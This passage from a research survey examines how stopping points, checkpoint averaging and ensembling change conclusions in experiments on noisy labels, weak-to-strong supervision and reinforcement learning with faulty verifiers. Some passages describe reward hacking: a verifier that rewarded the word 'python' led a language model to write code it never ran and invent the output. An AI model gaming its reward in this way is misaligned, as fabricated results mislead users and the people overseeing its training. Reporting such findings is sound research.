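Sierra and colleagues suggest that early stopping interfered with the choice of hyperparameters. They chose each model's settings by the Brier score over the whole period, but decided when to stop training by the model's own training objective on the same validation data. The two criteria can favour different models. DeepHit's objective includes a term that rewards ranking patients correctly, which may be why early stopping improved one of its ranking scores but made its probabilities less accurate. The search also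 included settings with dropout and weight decay, so there may have been little overfitting left for early stopping to prevent.

This result comes from one small dataset and two models, so it doesn't justify preferring fixed budgets in general. It also doesn't conflict with the large gaps between early-stopped and converged models under label noise, because these data had no deliberately wrong labels to memorise. It is evidence against treating early stopping as a harmless default when comparing models.

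### What a re-run can establish

When a second stopping rule reverses a result, the original conclusion depended on the rule. The re-run cannot show which rule was right, because that depends on how people will use the model. At 20% noise, for example, either Mixup or M-correction can be the better choice. The same applies when researchers reverse a result by averaging or combining checkpoints after training.

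Some re-runs also correct an unequal comparison. Zhu and colleagues gave the simple baseline the same clean labels as its competitors, so their result is a reason to distrust the original conclusion, not just to qualify it. Scoring the same two runs at another epoch is a different kind of test, because the original comparison may have been fair at its own evaluation point.

Unequal tuning can make the stopping point appear to change which method wins. One SelectMix hyperparameter controls how evenly the method blends two images. The figures below are for the noisiest human labels on CIFAR-10.

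| Method | Peak | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PuzzleMix | 88.81% | 76.64% |
| SelectMix, setting of 0.1 | 87.86% | 78.14% |
| SelectMix, setting of 1.0 | 90.48% | 90.21% |

SelectMix trails PuzzleMix at the peak and leads at the end with a setting of 0.1, but leads at both points with a setting of 1.0. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1.0 increased SelectMix's peak by only 2.6 points but its final accuracy by 12.1. Stopping gaps can thus be much more sensitive to tuning than peaks are, and researchers who tune each method for its peak may leave some methods with larger gaps than necessary. PuzzleMix might also have a better setting. Something seems to have been wrong with its set-up on MNIST, where it peaked at 24% with 20% noise, while standard training reached 99.6%.

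Tuning can reverse a ranking even when the stopping point stays the same. In the survival benchmark, Sierra and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and measured Antolini's C-index. With settings chosen by the Brier score, DeSurv scored 0.679 and DeepHit 0.626. When they chose DeepHit's settings by its own objective instead, its score rose to 0.684, slightly above DeSurv's. This reversal came from the criterion for choosing DeepHit's settings, so it is not evidence that DeepHit has a better design.

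Bai and colleagues argued that a single stopping time is wrong for a deep network, because label noise harms the later layers sooner than the earlier ones. They tested this by freezing the early layers after different amounts of training on noisy labels and retraining the rest on clean labels. Features from the middle of the network stayed useful for longer than those near the output. Their method therefore trains the whole network for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, then resets the later layers and retrains them for only a few epochs.

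With 20% symmetric noise, Bai and colleagues' method of treating the layers differently gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for ordinary early stopping. But the standard network in the *SelectMix* experiments, with the same network type and noise rate and a similar training schedule, peaked at 86.1%. Bai and colleagues' baseline had probably stopped some way short of the best checkpoint that ordinary training can reach, which may explain part of the 3.3-point gain. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers and the 86.1% is a peak accuracy.

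Ma and colleagues made the comparison fairer by running every method on the same data with the same network. But they kept the optimiser and learning rate recommended by each method's authors, who had mostly worked with ordinary photographs. A method whose recommended settings happened to suit medical images would have had an advantage at every evaluation point.

A stricter test would give every method the same number of tuning trials and the same validation labels, and would tune each method separately for each evaluation point. If the ranking still reversed over several seeds, tuning would be a much less likely explanation. None of these comparisons did all of that, so the largest reversals, such as the 30-point one on PathMNIST, are much better evidence than reversals of a point or two.

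## Experiments with averaged and combined checkpoints

A team can average the weights of many checkpoints from one run, or combine the predictions of networks from several runs, and the result is usually more accurate than a typical checkpoint. The epoch that gives the best single checkpoint may then be the wrong place to stop. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested this on human label noise in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. The title refers to cases in which the checkpoints in one set perform worse individually than those in another, but better once averaged or combined.

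### Three ways to transform a trained network

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits *z* by one number, τ, which the team chooses to minimise the loss on validation data:

$$z'(x) = \frac{z(x;\theta)}{\tau}.$$

θ stands for the network's weights. A τ above 1 makes the network less confident. With two classes, for example, τ = 2 turns a probability of 99% into 91%, and if that prediction is wrong, its loss falls from 4.6 to 2.4. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a single network ranks the classes by probability, so it cannot change that network's accuracy. It affects the choice of epoch only if the team monitors loss.

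An ensemble combines *K* networks from separate training runs. Ranjan and colleagues scaled each network's logits and then averaged them:

$$z_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z(x;\theta_k)}{\tau_k}.$$

Weight averaging combines the networks' weights instead of their outputs:

$$z_{\text{avg}}(x) = z\!\left(x;\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i\right).$$

Ranjan and colleagues used stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averaging the checkpoints from the end of every epoch up to the stopping point with equal weight. Stopping at epoch 60 therefore means averaging 60 checkpoints. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any other, whereas an ensemble of eight takes about eight times as much.

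### Why averaging can cancel fitted noise

Suppose that several networks train on the same data from different random starting points. Part of their expected squared error is common to all of them, and the rest is specific to each network. If *c* is the common part and *v* the specific part, averaging the predictions of *E* networks gives an error of

$$c + \frac{v}{E}.$$

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) use this decomposition in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* to explain why an ensemble can benefit from longer training. The numbers below are invented.

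| | Common error *c* | Specific error *v* | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.283 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.238 |

Between the two checkpoints, each network learns more of the real pattern but also picks up errors of its own. A single network performs better at the early checkpoint, and an ensemble of four or more performs better at the late one. Averaging does not reduce *c*, so if annotators consistently mistake hamsters for mice and every network learns the mistake, the ensemble will make it too.

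Yang and colleagues measured the specific part directly by training 20 copies of one small language model on the same 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for 40 epochs. The part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*E*, as the formula predicts. During training, it was nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps, then grew about tenfold by the end.

Weight averaging within a single run can cancel errors only if they differ from one epoch to the next. Ranjan and colleagues found that predictions on wrongly labelled training images changed between consecutive epochs about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled ones. During the period when averaging reversed the trend in test error, the averaged network also fitted more of the correct labels and fewer of the wrong ones than the latest checkpoint did.

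They illustrated the same effect for ensembles using points on two interleaved spirals, with 20% of the labels flipped. Each network's decision boundary had spikes around the mislabelled points, while the boundary of a 16-network ensemble still followed the spirals but without most of the spikes. The test is weaker than it looks because each network trained on a different random half of the data, so many of the mislabelled points that distorted one network's boundary were missing from the others' training data.

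### Stopping points on human labels

Ranjan and colleagues' main experiments used CIFAR-N, the CIFAR images that Wei and colleagues had paid workers to relabel. They trained eight ResNet18s on each set of labels, each initialised from pretrained weights and trained for 100 epochs with a smoothly decaying learning rate. They used 40,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

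On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, a single network had its lowest test error near epoch 5, while the ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest near epoch 60. Between epochs 5 and 50, the latest checkpoint's error rose while the averaged network's error fell. Both curves come from the same training runs, so the preferred stopping point changed only because the model being evaluated changed.

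The next table shows how this affected test error when the team chose the epoch using validation data. "Usual selection" means finding the best epoch for individual checkpoints, then transforming the networks. "Selection after averaging" means finding the epoch at which the transformed model is best. Both transformations include temperature scaling.

| Training labels | Single network | SWA, usual selection | SWA, selection after averaging | SWA ensemble, usual selection | SWA ensemble, selection after averaging |
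|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% | 8.30% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% | 44.30% | 42.88% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 33.83% | 32.67% | 32.69% | 29.90% | 29.94% |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 58.68% | 54.94% | 53.18% | 51.34% | 50.26% |

With the original labels, choosing the epoch before or after averaging made no practical difference. With the noisiest labels, weight averaging cut the error by 0.7 points under the usual selection and by 2.7 points when the team chose the epoch for the averaged network. The underlying error rates each have a standard error of about 0.7 points, but the direction was consistent. On three other sets of CIFAR-10N labels, each about 18% wrong, selection after averaging lowered the ensemble's error by 1.3 to 1.4 points.

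On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the validation data selected epochs 10 and 24, which are much closer together than 5 and 60. The choices for four sets of labels were:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Epoch for a single network | Epoch for the ensemble | Single-network error at those epochs | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 94 | 58 | 19.2%, 22.2% | 15.9%, 15.7% |
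| CIFAR-10N, first annotator | 17% | 22 | 67 | 28.6%, 31.6% | 24.8%, 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 40% | 10 | 24 | 46.8%, 49.7% | 44.3%, 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 40% | 91 | 32 | 58.7%, 63.5% | 51.3%, 50.3% |

In every row, the better ensemble consists of networks that are about three to five points worse individually. But the ensemble's best epoch is not always later than that of a single network. For the majority-vote labels and CIFAR-100N, single networks were best near the end of training, after a second descent in test error, while the ensemble was best much earlier.

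The choice of epoch also affected a comparison between training methods. Ranjan and colleagues repeated the experiments with SOP, a loss designed for noisy labels. On the first annotator's labels, with weight averaging and the epoch chosen in the usual way, the error was 24.5% with SOP and 27.1% with the standard loss. When they chose the best epoch for the averaged network, the error with the standard loss fell to 24.8%, while SOP's stayed at 24.5%. Almost all of SOP's 2.6-point advantage had come from stopping the standard runs at the wrong epoch for averaging.

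### Network width and learning rate

Ranjan and colleagues also varied the width of the ResNet18s trained on the noisiest labels and measured their error after all 100 epochs. A single network had its lowest error at a width of about 10, but the weight-averaged ensemble had its lowest at about 50, close to the standard width of 64. This fits the finding that model-wise double descent, the peak in test error as width increases, occurs largely at the last epoch. Choosing the width by testing single networks would therefore give one far too small for the ensemble. The experiment did not test which width would have the lowest error if every network stopped at its own best epoch.

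The learning-rate experiment used a deeper network, DenseNet121, to sort satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The labels in this dataset, FMoW, are mostly right, but the image alone often does not determine the answer. Of three learning-rate schedules, the constant one gave the worst single networks but the best averaged and combined ones. A constant rate keeps the weights moving, so the checkpoints differ more and averaging cancels more variation.

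With the constant rate, single networks had an error of 43.2%. An ensemble of eight had an error of 37.9% with usual selection and 34.9% with selection after averaging, which chose epoch 48 out of 50. Single networks did about as well at that epoch as at the epochs that usual selection had chosen, so the extra training helped only the ensemble, by three points. On test images from later years than the training images, the ensemble's gain was 5.2 points.

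Selection after averaging did not always help. On Reddit-12k, where the task is to identify a forum from the pattern of replies in a discussion, it raised the ensemble's error from 50.3% to 51.3%. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that this may be because their method stops all the runs at the same epoch, whereas the usual method chooses an epoch for each run separately. They expect no benefit when a single network improves throughout training, which may happen with little noise, strong regularisation or abundant data.

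### Scores on correct labels

Ranjan and colleagues measured the CIFAR-N error rates above against the noisy labels, not the true classes. They took their validation and test images from the relabelled set because practitioners with noisy data seldom have correct labels. On the noisiest set, a classifier that always predicted the true class would have an error of about 40%.

The conversion for symmetric noise would put the best ensemble's true error at about 4.8%. That is hard to believe, since the same kind of ensemble had an error of 8.2% when trained and tested on the original labels. More likely, the networks learned some of the annotators' habitual mistakes and scored well by repeating them on the test set. Part of the gain from a later epoch could also come from repeating these mistakes, so these results cannot show that the later ensemble recognises the true classes better.

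Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, did test on correct labels. Their average gives more weight to recent checkpoints:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where α is slightly below 1. They trained ResNet-34s for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100N. The averaged network peaked at 65.2% accuracy around epoch 100, and the best single network reached only 55.5%, near the end of training. By then the averaged network had also fallen to 55.5%. A last-epoch comparison would have found no benefit from averaging, while a comparison of each at its best found one of almost ten points.

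On this dataset, averaging moved the best epoch earlier, as it had for Ranjan and colleagues' ensemble. The learning rate explains much of this. As it decays towards zero, the weights stop changing and the average converges on the latest checkpoint, including whatever that checkpoint has memorised. Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute the memorisation to the falling learning rate rather than to longer training itself. When each network had fitted 90% of the correct training labels, the averaged network had memorised 28.8% of the wrong ones and the single network had memorised 68.2%.

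On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the averaged network reached 86.7%, compared with 78.1% for single networks at roughly the same epochs. It also beat the 83.8% that Wei and colleagues published for Co-teaching, but remained well below DivideMix, at 92.6%. The comparison with Co-teaching somewhat favours averaging, because Morales-Brotons and colleagues chose the epoch using held-out images whose labels were almost certainly correct. Their validation accuracy of about 85% would hardly be possible if 40% of those labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues did not state which epoch they scored.

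### Language models

Ranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B for six epochs on Guanaco, a set of about 9,000 highly rated chatbot conversations. The label in this task is the next token, which is unpredictable even when it is correct because many different words can acceptably continue a sentence. Single models predicted the wrong next token 32.8% of the time. Weight averaging lowered this error to 30.8% with the usual selection and 29.7% with selection after averaging. Ensembles of weight-averaged models had errors of 30.2% and 28.9%, respectively.

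The effect on MMLU, a test of knowledge made up of multiple-choice exam questions, was small. Single models scored 46.6%, and weight-averaged models with selection after averaging scored 47.0%. For the ensemble, Ranjan and colleagues report that the gain in MMLU accuracy was more than 1.5 times as large with this kind of selection as with the usual kind. Single runs varied a great deal.

More recent work has found the same shift in pretraining, when a language model first learns from general text. Yang and colleagues trained models for multiple epochs on 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on new text reached a minimum and then rose, and averaging the logits of several models reduced the rise and delayed the minimum. Across six model sizes, the best epoch grew roughly as the number of averaged models to the power 0.27, so it came about 45% later for four models than for one. *Pre-training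 under infinite compute* (2025) reports that each member of a very large ensemble would benefit from more epochs and less weight decay than a single model would.

Neither study used deliberately wrong labels. Yang and colleagues' main stopping theory assumes noise-free labels, so it shows that averaging can change the best epoch even when there are no label errors to memorise. In some versions of that theory, the best stopping time levels off as more models are added to the ensemble. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that earlier rules for training on limited text did not account for the number of ensemble members.

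### Choosing the epoch for the final model

Two later studies support monitoring the transformed model. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) considers temperature scaling alone. It divides the loss into a part due to badly scaled confidence, which rescaling can correct after training, and a part that rescaling cannot remove. The usual validation loss can reach its minimum when neither part is at its lowest. Choosing the epoch by the loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test loss across several architectures and types of data.

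Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared stopping each member of an ensemble separately with stopping all of them when the ensemble's validation loss no longer improved. On image, graph, tabular and text tasks, tuning the ensemble as a whole generally matched or beat tuning each member separately, but the size of the benefit varied widely. Joint stopping adds little computation if the members train in parallel, but it requires validation examples that no member has trained on, so the members cannot each hold out a different part of the data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose partly overlapping validation sets as a compromise.

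*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging on standard benchmarks, using seven combinations of architecture and dataset. Averaging sped up training considerably but improved generalisation only mildly. The gains on CIFAR-10's original labels were similarly small. These results suggest that the ten-point gain on CIFAR-100N depends on there being many wrong labels and on stopping before the averaged model fits them.

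## Evidence from language models trained on imperfect labels

Teams usually fine-tune a pretrained large language model for only a few epochs, so it seldom reaches interpolation. The stopping point can still matter, because in some experiments accuracy peaks and then declines within the first epoch.

### Learning from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. They worked at OpenAI and wanted an analogy for a future problem in AI safety, in which people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each experiment had three steps:

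1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, and record its predictions on new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those predictions, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune the larger model on correct labels instead, to find the strong ceiling, the accuracy it could have reached.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

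$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

In one image experiment, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. How much accuracy a change in PGR represents depends on the size of that gap. A rise of 15 PGR points would mean 2.7 points of accuracy here, but only 0.6 if the ceiling were four points above the supervisor.

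The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, with different training lengths and stopping rules. In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

| Task | Epochs | Stopping rule | Gain in PGR from stopping on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | 2 | Accuracy on held-out weak labels | About 10 points |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | None | Not given |
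| Reward modelling | 1 | None | About 5 points |

The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language datasets, but in reward modelling students usually recovered only about a tenth. The two figures come from different evaluation points, but this cannot explain the contrast, because stopping training at its best point in both settings would have raised the language result more than the reward-modelling result.

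### Stopping on true labels

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. When the two were closer in ability, accuracy typically rose throughout. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end.

This decline differs from the one in the digit experiments, where networks memorised individual wrong labels over many epochs. A strong student can learn its supervisor's systematic errors and repeat them on examples that neither model has seen. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

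They called stopping on true labels cheating and did not count it as a valid method, because the experiments are meant to represent a situation in which nobody can supply such labels. They also noted that peak scores are biased slightly upward. They took the result as a sign that imitating the supervisor's errors does real damage, and that a legitimate stopping rule or better regularisation might prevent some of it.

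Stopping on held-out weak labels, the legitimate rule they used, achieved only about a third of the possible gain. The checkpoint it selected scored about 10 PGR points below the best checkpoint, which scored about 15 points above the final one. Noisy validation had worked much better on images with random label errors, but here, as in the experiments with keyword rules, the validation labels shared the training labels' errors.

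The evaluation point also affects how much one of their remedies, the confidence loss, appears to help. This added loss term reinforces the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, choosing the stopping point with true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Scoring each method at its peak therefore reduces the confidence loss's advantage by roughly 10 points. The advantage would still be large with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where the confidence loss had raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

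Burns and colleagues also tried averaging the student's weights during training and saw no improvement. One would expect this if the harm comes from consistent errors, because averaging cannot cancel them.

### Later experiments and theory

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports the same kind of overfitting in three series of language models on two mathematical benchmarks. Filtering out wrong labels did not fully solve the problem, because it could also lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student model weak on hard ones. A two-stage method that improved both labels and questions substantially raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), to as much as 100% for some models.

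Theorists disagree about whether early stopping is necessary, mainly because they make different assumptions about the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, when data are abundant, a strong model stopped early can fit all the correctly labelled training examples and generalise beyond its supervisor. According to the paper, early stopping is not strictly required in its setting, where the training set is finite. It is essential in an earlier theory the paper discusses, because there the strong model trains on the whole distribution of weakly labelled data. With a finite training set, the model can match every recorded label and still differ from the supervisor on other inputs.

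*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) gives an extreme theoretical example in which the weak labels become almost as unreliable as random guesses and the strong model can imitate them perfectly, yet it still generalises because it has so many of them. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses how stopping time interacts with the supervisor's capacity and the complexity of the task. These results show that there is no general answer to when the strong model should stop training, but neither paper models a language model's pretraining.

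### Wrong answers in arithmetic

Two recent studies of arithmetic show that a model can fit wrong labels without becoming less accurate on new problems. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the true answer to nearly all the wrongly labelled training problems, although they had never seen those answers as labels. They then memorised the wrong answers, and by the end of training they had near-perfect accuracy on the wrong labels, the correct labels and new problems. The memorised fraction was therefore close to 100% and the stopping gap close to zero.

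In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels, but their test accuracy improved substantially only much later, a pattern known as grokking. With each of three optimisers, the models fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, especially at low noise rates. Early stopping with a patience rule could have ended these runs before the models generalised.

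Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because one exact rule gives every correct answer, and a wrong answer to one sum need not affect the answer to another. The language datasets of Burns and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The LLaMA-2 experiments with averaged checkpoints and the study in which noise-handling methods often failed to help BERT are also relevant.

The best stopping point in fine-tuning can also depend on whether it is chosen by loss or accuracy. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a language model's test perplexity worsened sharply to 16 (an average loss of about 2.8 per token) after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed above 70%. The experiment was about long training rather than wrong labels.

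### Errors that a model can learn

A model's mistakes follow from what it has learned, so another model can often predict them, whereas random flips have no such pattern. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of the examples in a two-class task. If the errors are random, a student that has learned the true rule is 100% accurate and agrees with 80% of the labels on new examples. If the supervisor mislabels the longest 20% of the texts, a student can agree with every label by also learning the effect of length, but its true accuracy is then 80%.

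Whether this produces a peak in accuracy depends on how quickly the student learns the error. If the effect of length is harder to learn than the task, accuracy rises towards 100% and later falls to 80%, so early stopping helps. If both are equally easy to learn, accuracy can rise directly to 80% and stay there. The stopping gap would then be zero even though the wrong labels had lowered accuracy by 20 points. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if there is another reason to think the model has not learned the errors.

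Burns and colleagues compared several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. With errors from a real weak model, accuracy often improved at first, and then the model overfit. Overfitting came much sooner when the wrong labels were on the longest texts.

A simpler experiment trained only a linear classifier, the student, on science questions, using fixed features from a language model. When the labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of those features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When random flips instead reduced the labels to the same accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels.

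### Reinforcement learning with a faulty checker

Wrong labels have a less direct effect in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to solve mathematical and programming problems. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program called a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, often by comparing it with a recorded answer. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable.

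If one of four answers earns the reward, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a wrong recorded answer matters most when the model produces it in some of its answers but not all.

Errors can also come from the verifier. If it rejects a share *f*₋ of correct answers and accepts a share *f*₊ of incorrect ones at random, the expected reward for being correct exceeds that for being incorrect by

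$$J = 1-f_- - f_+.$$

With 40% of rewards flipped in both directions, *J* is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a theory in which learning slows in proportion to *J* but continues as long as *J* is positive. If this is right, a run with random errors might score much worse than a clean one at a fixed step simply because it had not yet caught up.

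Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic errors on arithmetic problems with two small models. They trained for 500 steps on fresh problems and tracked the true success rate throughout. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning and had little effect on the final result. A verifier that rejected correct answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

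Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly all wrong answers, leaving the model little to learn from, and success levelled off too low. Another accepted any response containing a chosen word. In this experiment, Gupta and Joshi report final success of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" usually came with sound reasoning, but accepting "python" led the model to write code it could not run and invent the output.

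The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially the larger one. A longer run can remove most of the apparent harm from random errors, but it makes the harm from errors like the "python" one complete.

The evaluation point may explain some of the disagreement about random errors, but it is only one of several possible causes. Gupta and Joshi report that one study found a loss of at most 2 points when it flipped the rewards of up to 15% of answer groups, measured by the best validation reward. Another trained for a fixed number of epochs and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The second study also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the model. Restoring it raised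 the score under noise by about 6 points in a short test. The second study also penalised departures from the starting model, which can lower the final result under noise however long training lasts.

### The dispute over spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made the surprising claim that training can improve a language model even when it rewards wrong answers or gives rewards at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for a fixed 300 steps and then scored it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only selected wrong answers by 24.1, and giving random rewards by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from wrong-answer or random rewards, or got worse.

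In a revised version, Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing behaviours even when rewards are uninformative. One such behaviour was reasoning in Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90%. Originally, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. If every response had used code and accuracy with code had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is only about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must also have improved.

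Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct. When they removed these and trained the same model, its MATH-500 accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels, compared with a 5.0-point difference in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and Kang concluded that the hidden correct answers had inflated the earlier result.

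The two comparisons also used different evaluation points. Zhu and Kang trained for 600 steps, about when the model trained on correct labels reached its best average score across the benchmarks. The model trained on wrong labels had peaked at around step 200 and then declined. Part of their 9-point difference therefore probably comes from when the models were evaluated, and the difference would be smaller if each model were scored at its peak.

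Their results at other noise rates give a rough estimate of how much the hidden correct answers mattered. Average accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 with 100%. If accuracy falls linearly between those rates, removing 16.4% of correct answers would lower it by about 1.5 points, less than half of the 4-point difference between the studies. But accuracy may fall faster near 100%, and the studies also used different training set-ups. Neither paper isolates the effect of the extra 300 steps, so the evaluation point is only a plausible part of the explanation.

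Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that the model already tended to give as answers. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it already produced many of the answers that the verifier marked as correct. When they used random whole numbers as labels instead, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped those runs after two epochs to limit the collapse. One reason may be that some answers matched the random labels by chance. With 16 answers per problem, a single match gets an advantage of 3.9, even if its reasoning is poor.

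Human errors in training labels caused similar harm in a task that turns questions into database queries. Researchers corrected 62% of 600 training examples, and five large models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained with the original labels than with the corrected ones. They chose the length of training based on when the training reward stopped improving. This avoids using test data to decide when to stop, but a model can keep earning reward for matching wrong queries after its true accuracy has peaked.

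### Rival explanations

Data contamination may explain more of the apparent robustness than the stopping point does. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problems this way. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen retrieve answers from its pretraining data.

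Wu and colleagues repeated Shao and colleagues' training procedure and saw the same kind of improvement on MATH-500. Changing the problems, rather than the checkpoint, reversed this result. When they trained and tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

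The starting score was also in dispute. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers with official or standardised results and argued that low baselines had inflated the gains. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives the two starting scores for this model as 49.4% and 64.3%. The choice between them changes the result considerably:

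| Reward | Accuracy after 300 steps | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Selected wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct answers when gains are measured from the lower baseline, but 46% when measured from the higher one. The format reward shows no gain over the higher baseline. The order of the rewards stays the same because changing the baseline shifts all their gains by the same amount.

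Contamination may not fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper also found gains in other model families. It attributes these gains to the strength of the starting model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), 500 steps of random rewards had sharply different effects depending on whether the prompts contained instructions to solve a maths problem or only random tokens. Two starting models also responded differently to identical answers and rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved.

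### Few seeds and short runs

Many of these comparisons rest on very few training runs. Gupta and Joshi found that several central results depend on a single seed or a single pairing of model and verifier, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. In one experiment with a language model as the verifier, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers. At that rate, a team that ran three seeds would see no collapse one time in eight, and could report the method as safe.

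Small test sets add to the uncertainty. With one answer to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the standard error is about 2 points at 70% accuracy. Gupta and Joshi give Lv and colleagues' often-cited result as 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions and 75.9% with none flipped. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned despite the noise, but weak evidence about how much accuracy it lost. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of the questions.

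Short runs can miss a later decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers. Performance improved at first, then fell rapidly after the labels had become steadily less accurate. Masking the wrong labels kept performance stable. Gupta and Joshi describe a broader study in which every such self-generated reward eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. A comparison at step 300 could have made some of those rewards look robust. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint, along with the number of seeds or the variation between runs.
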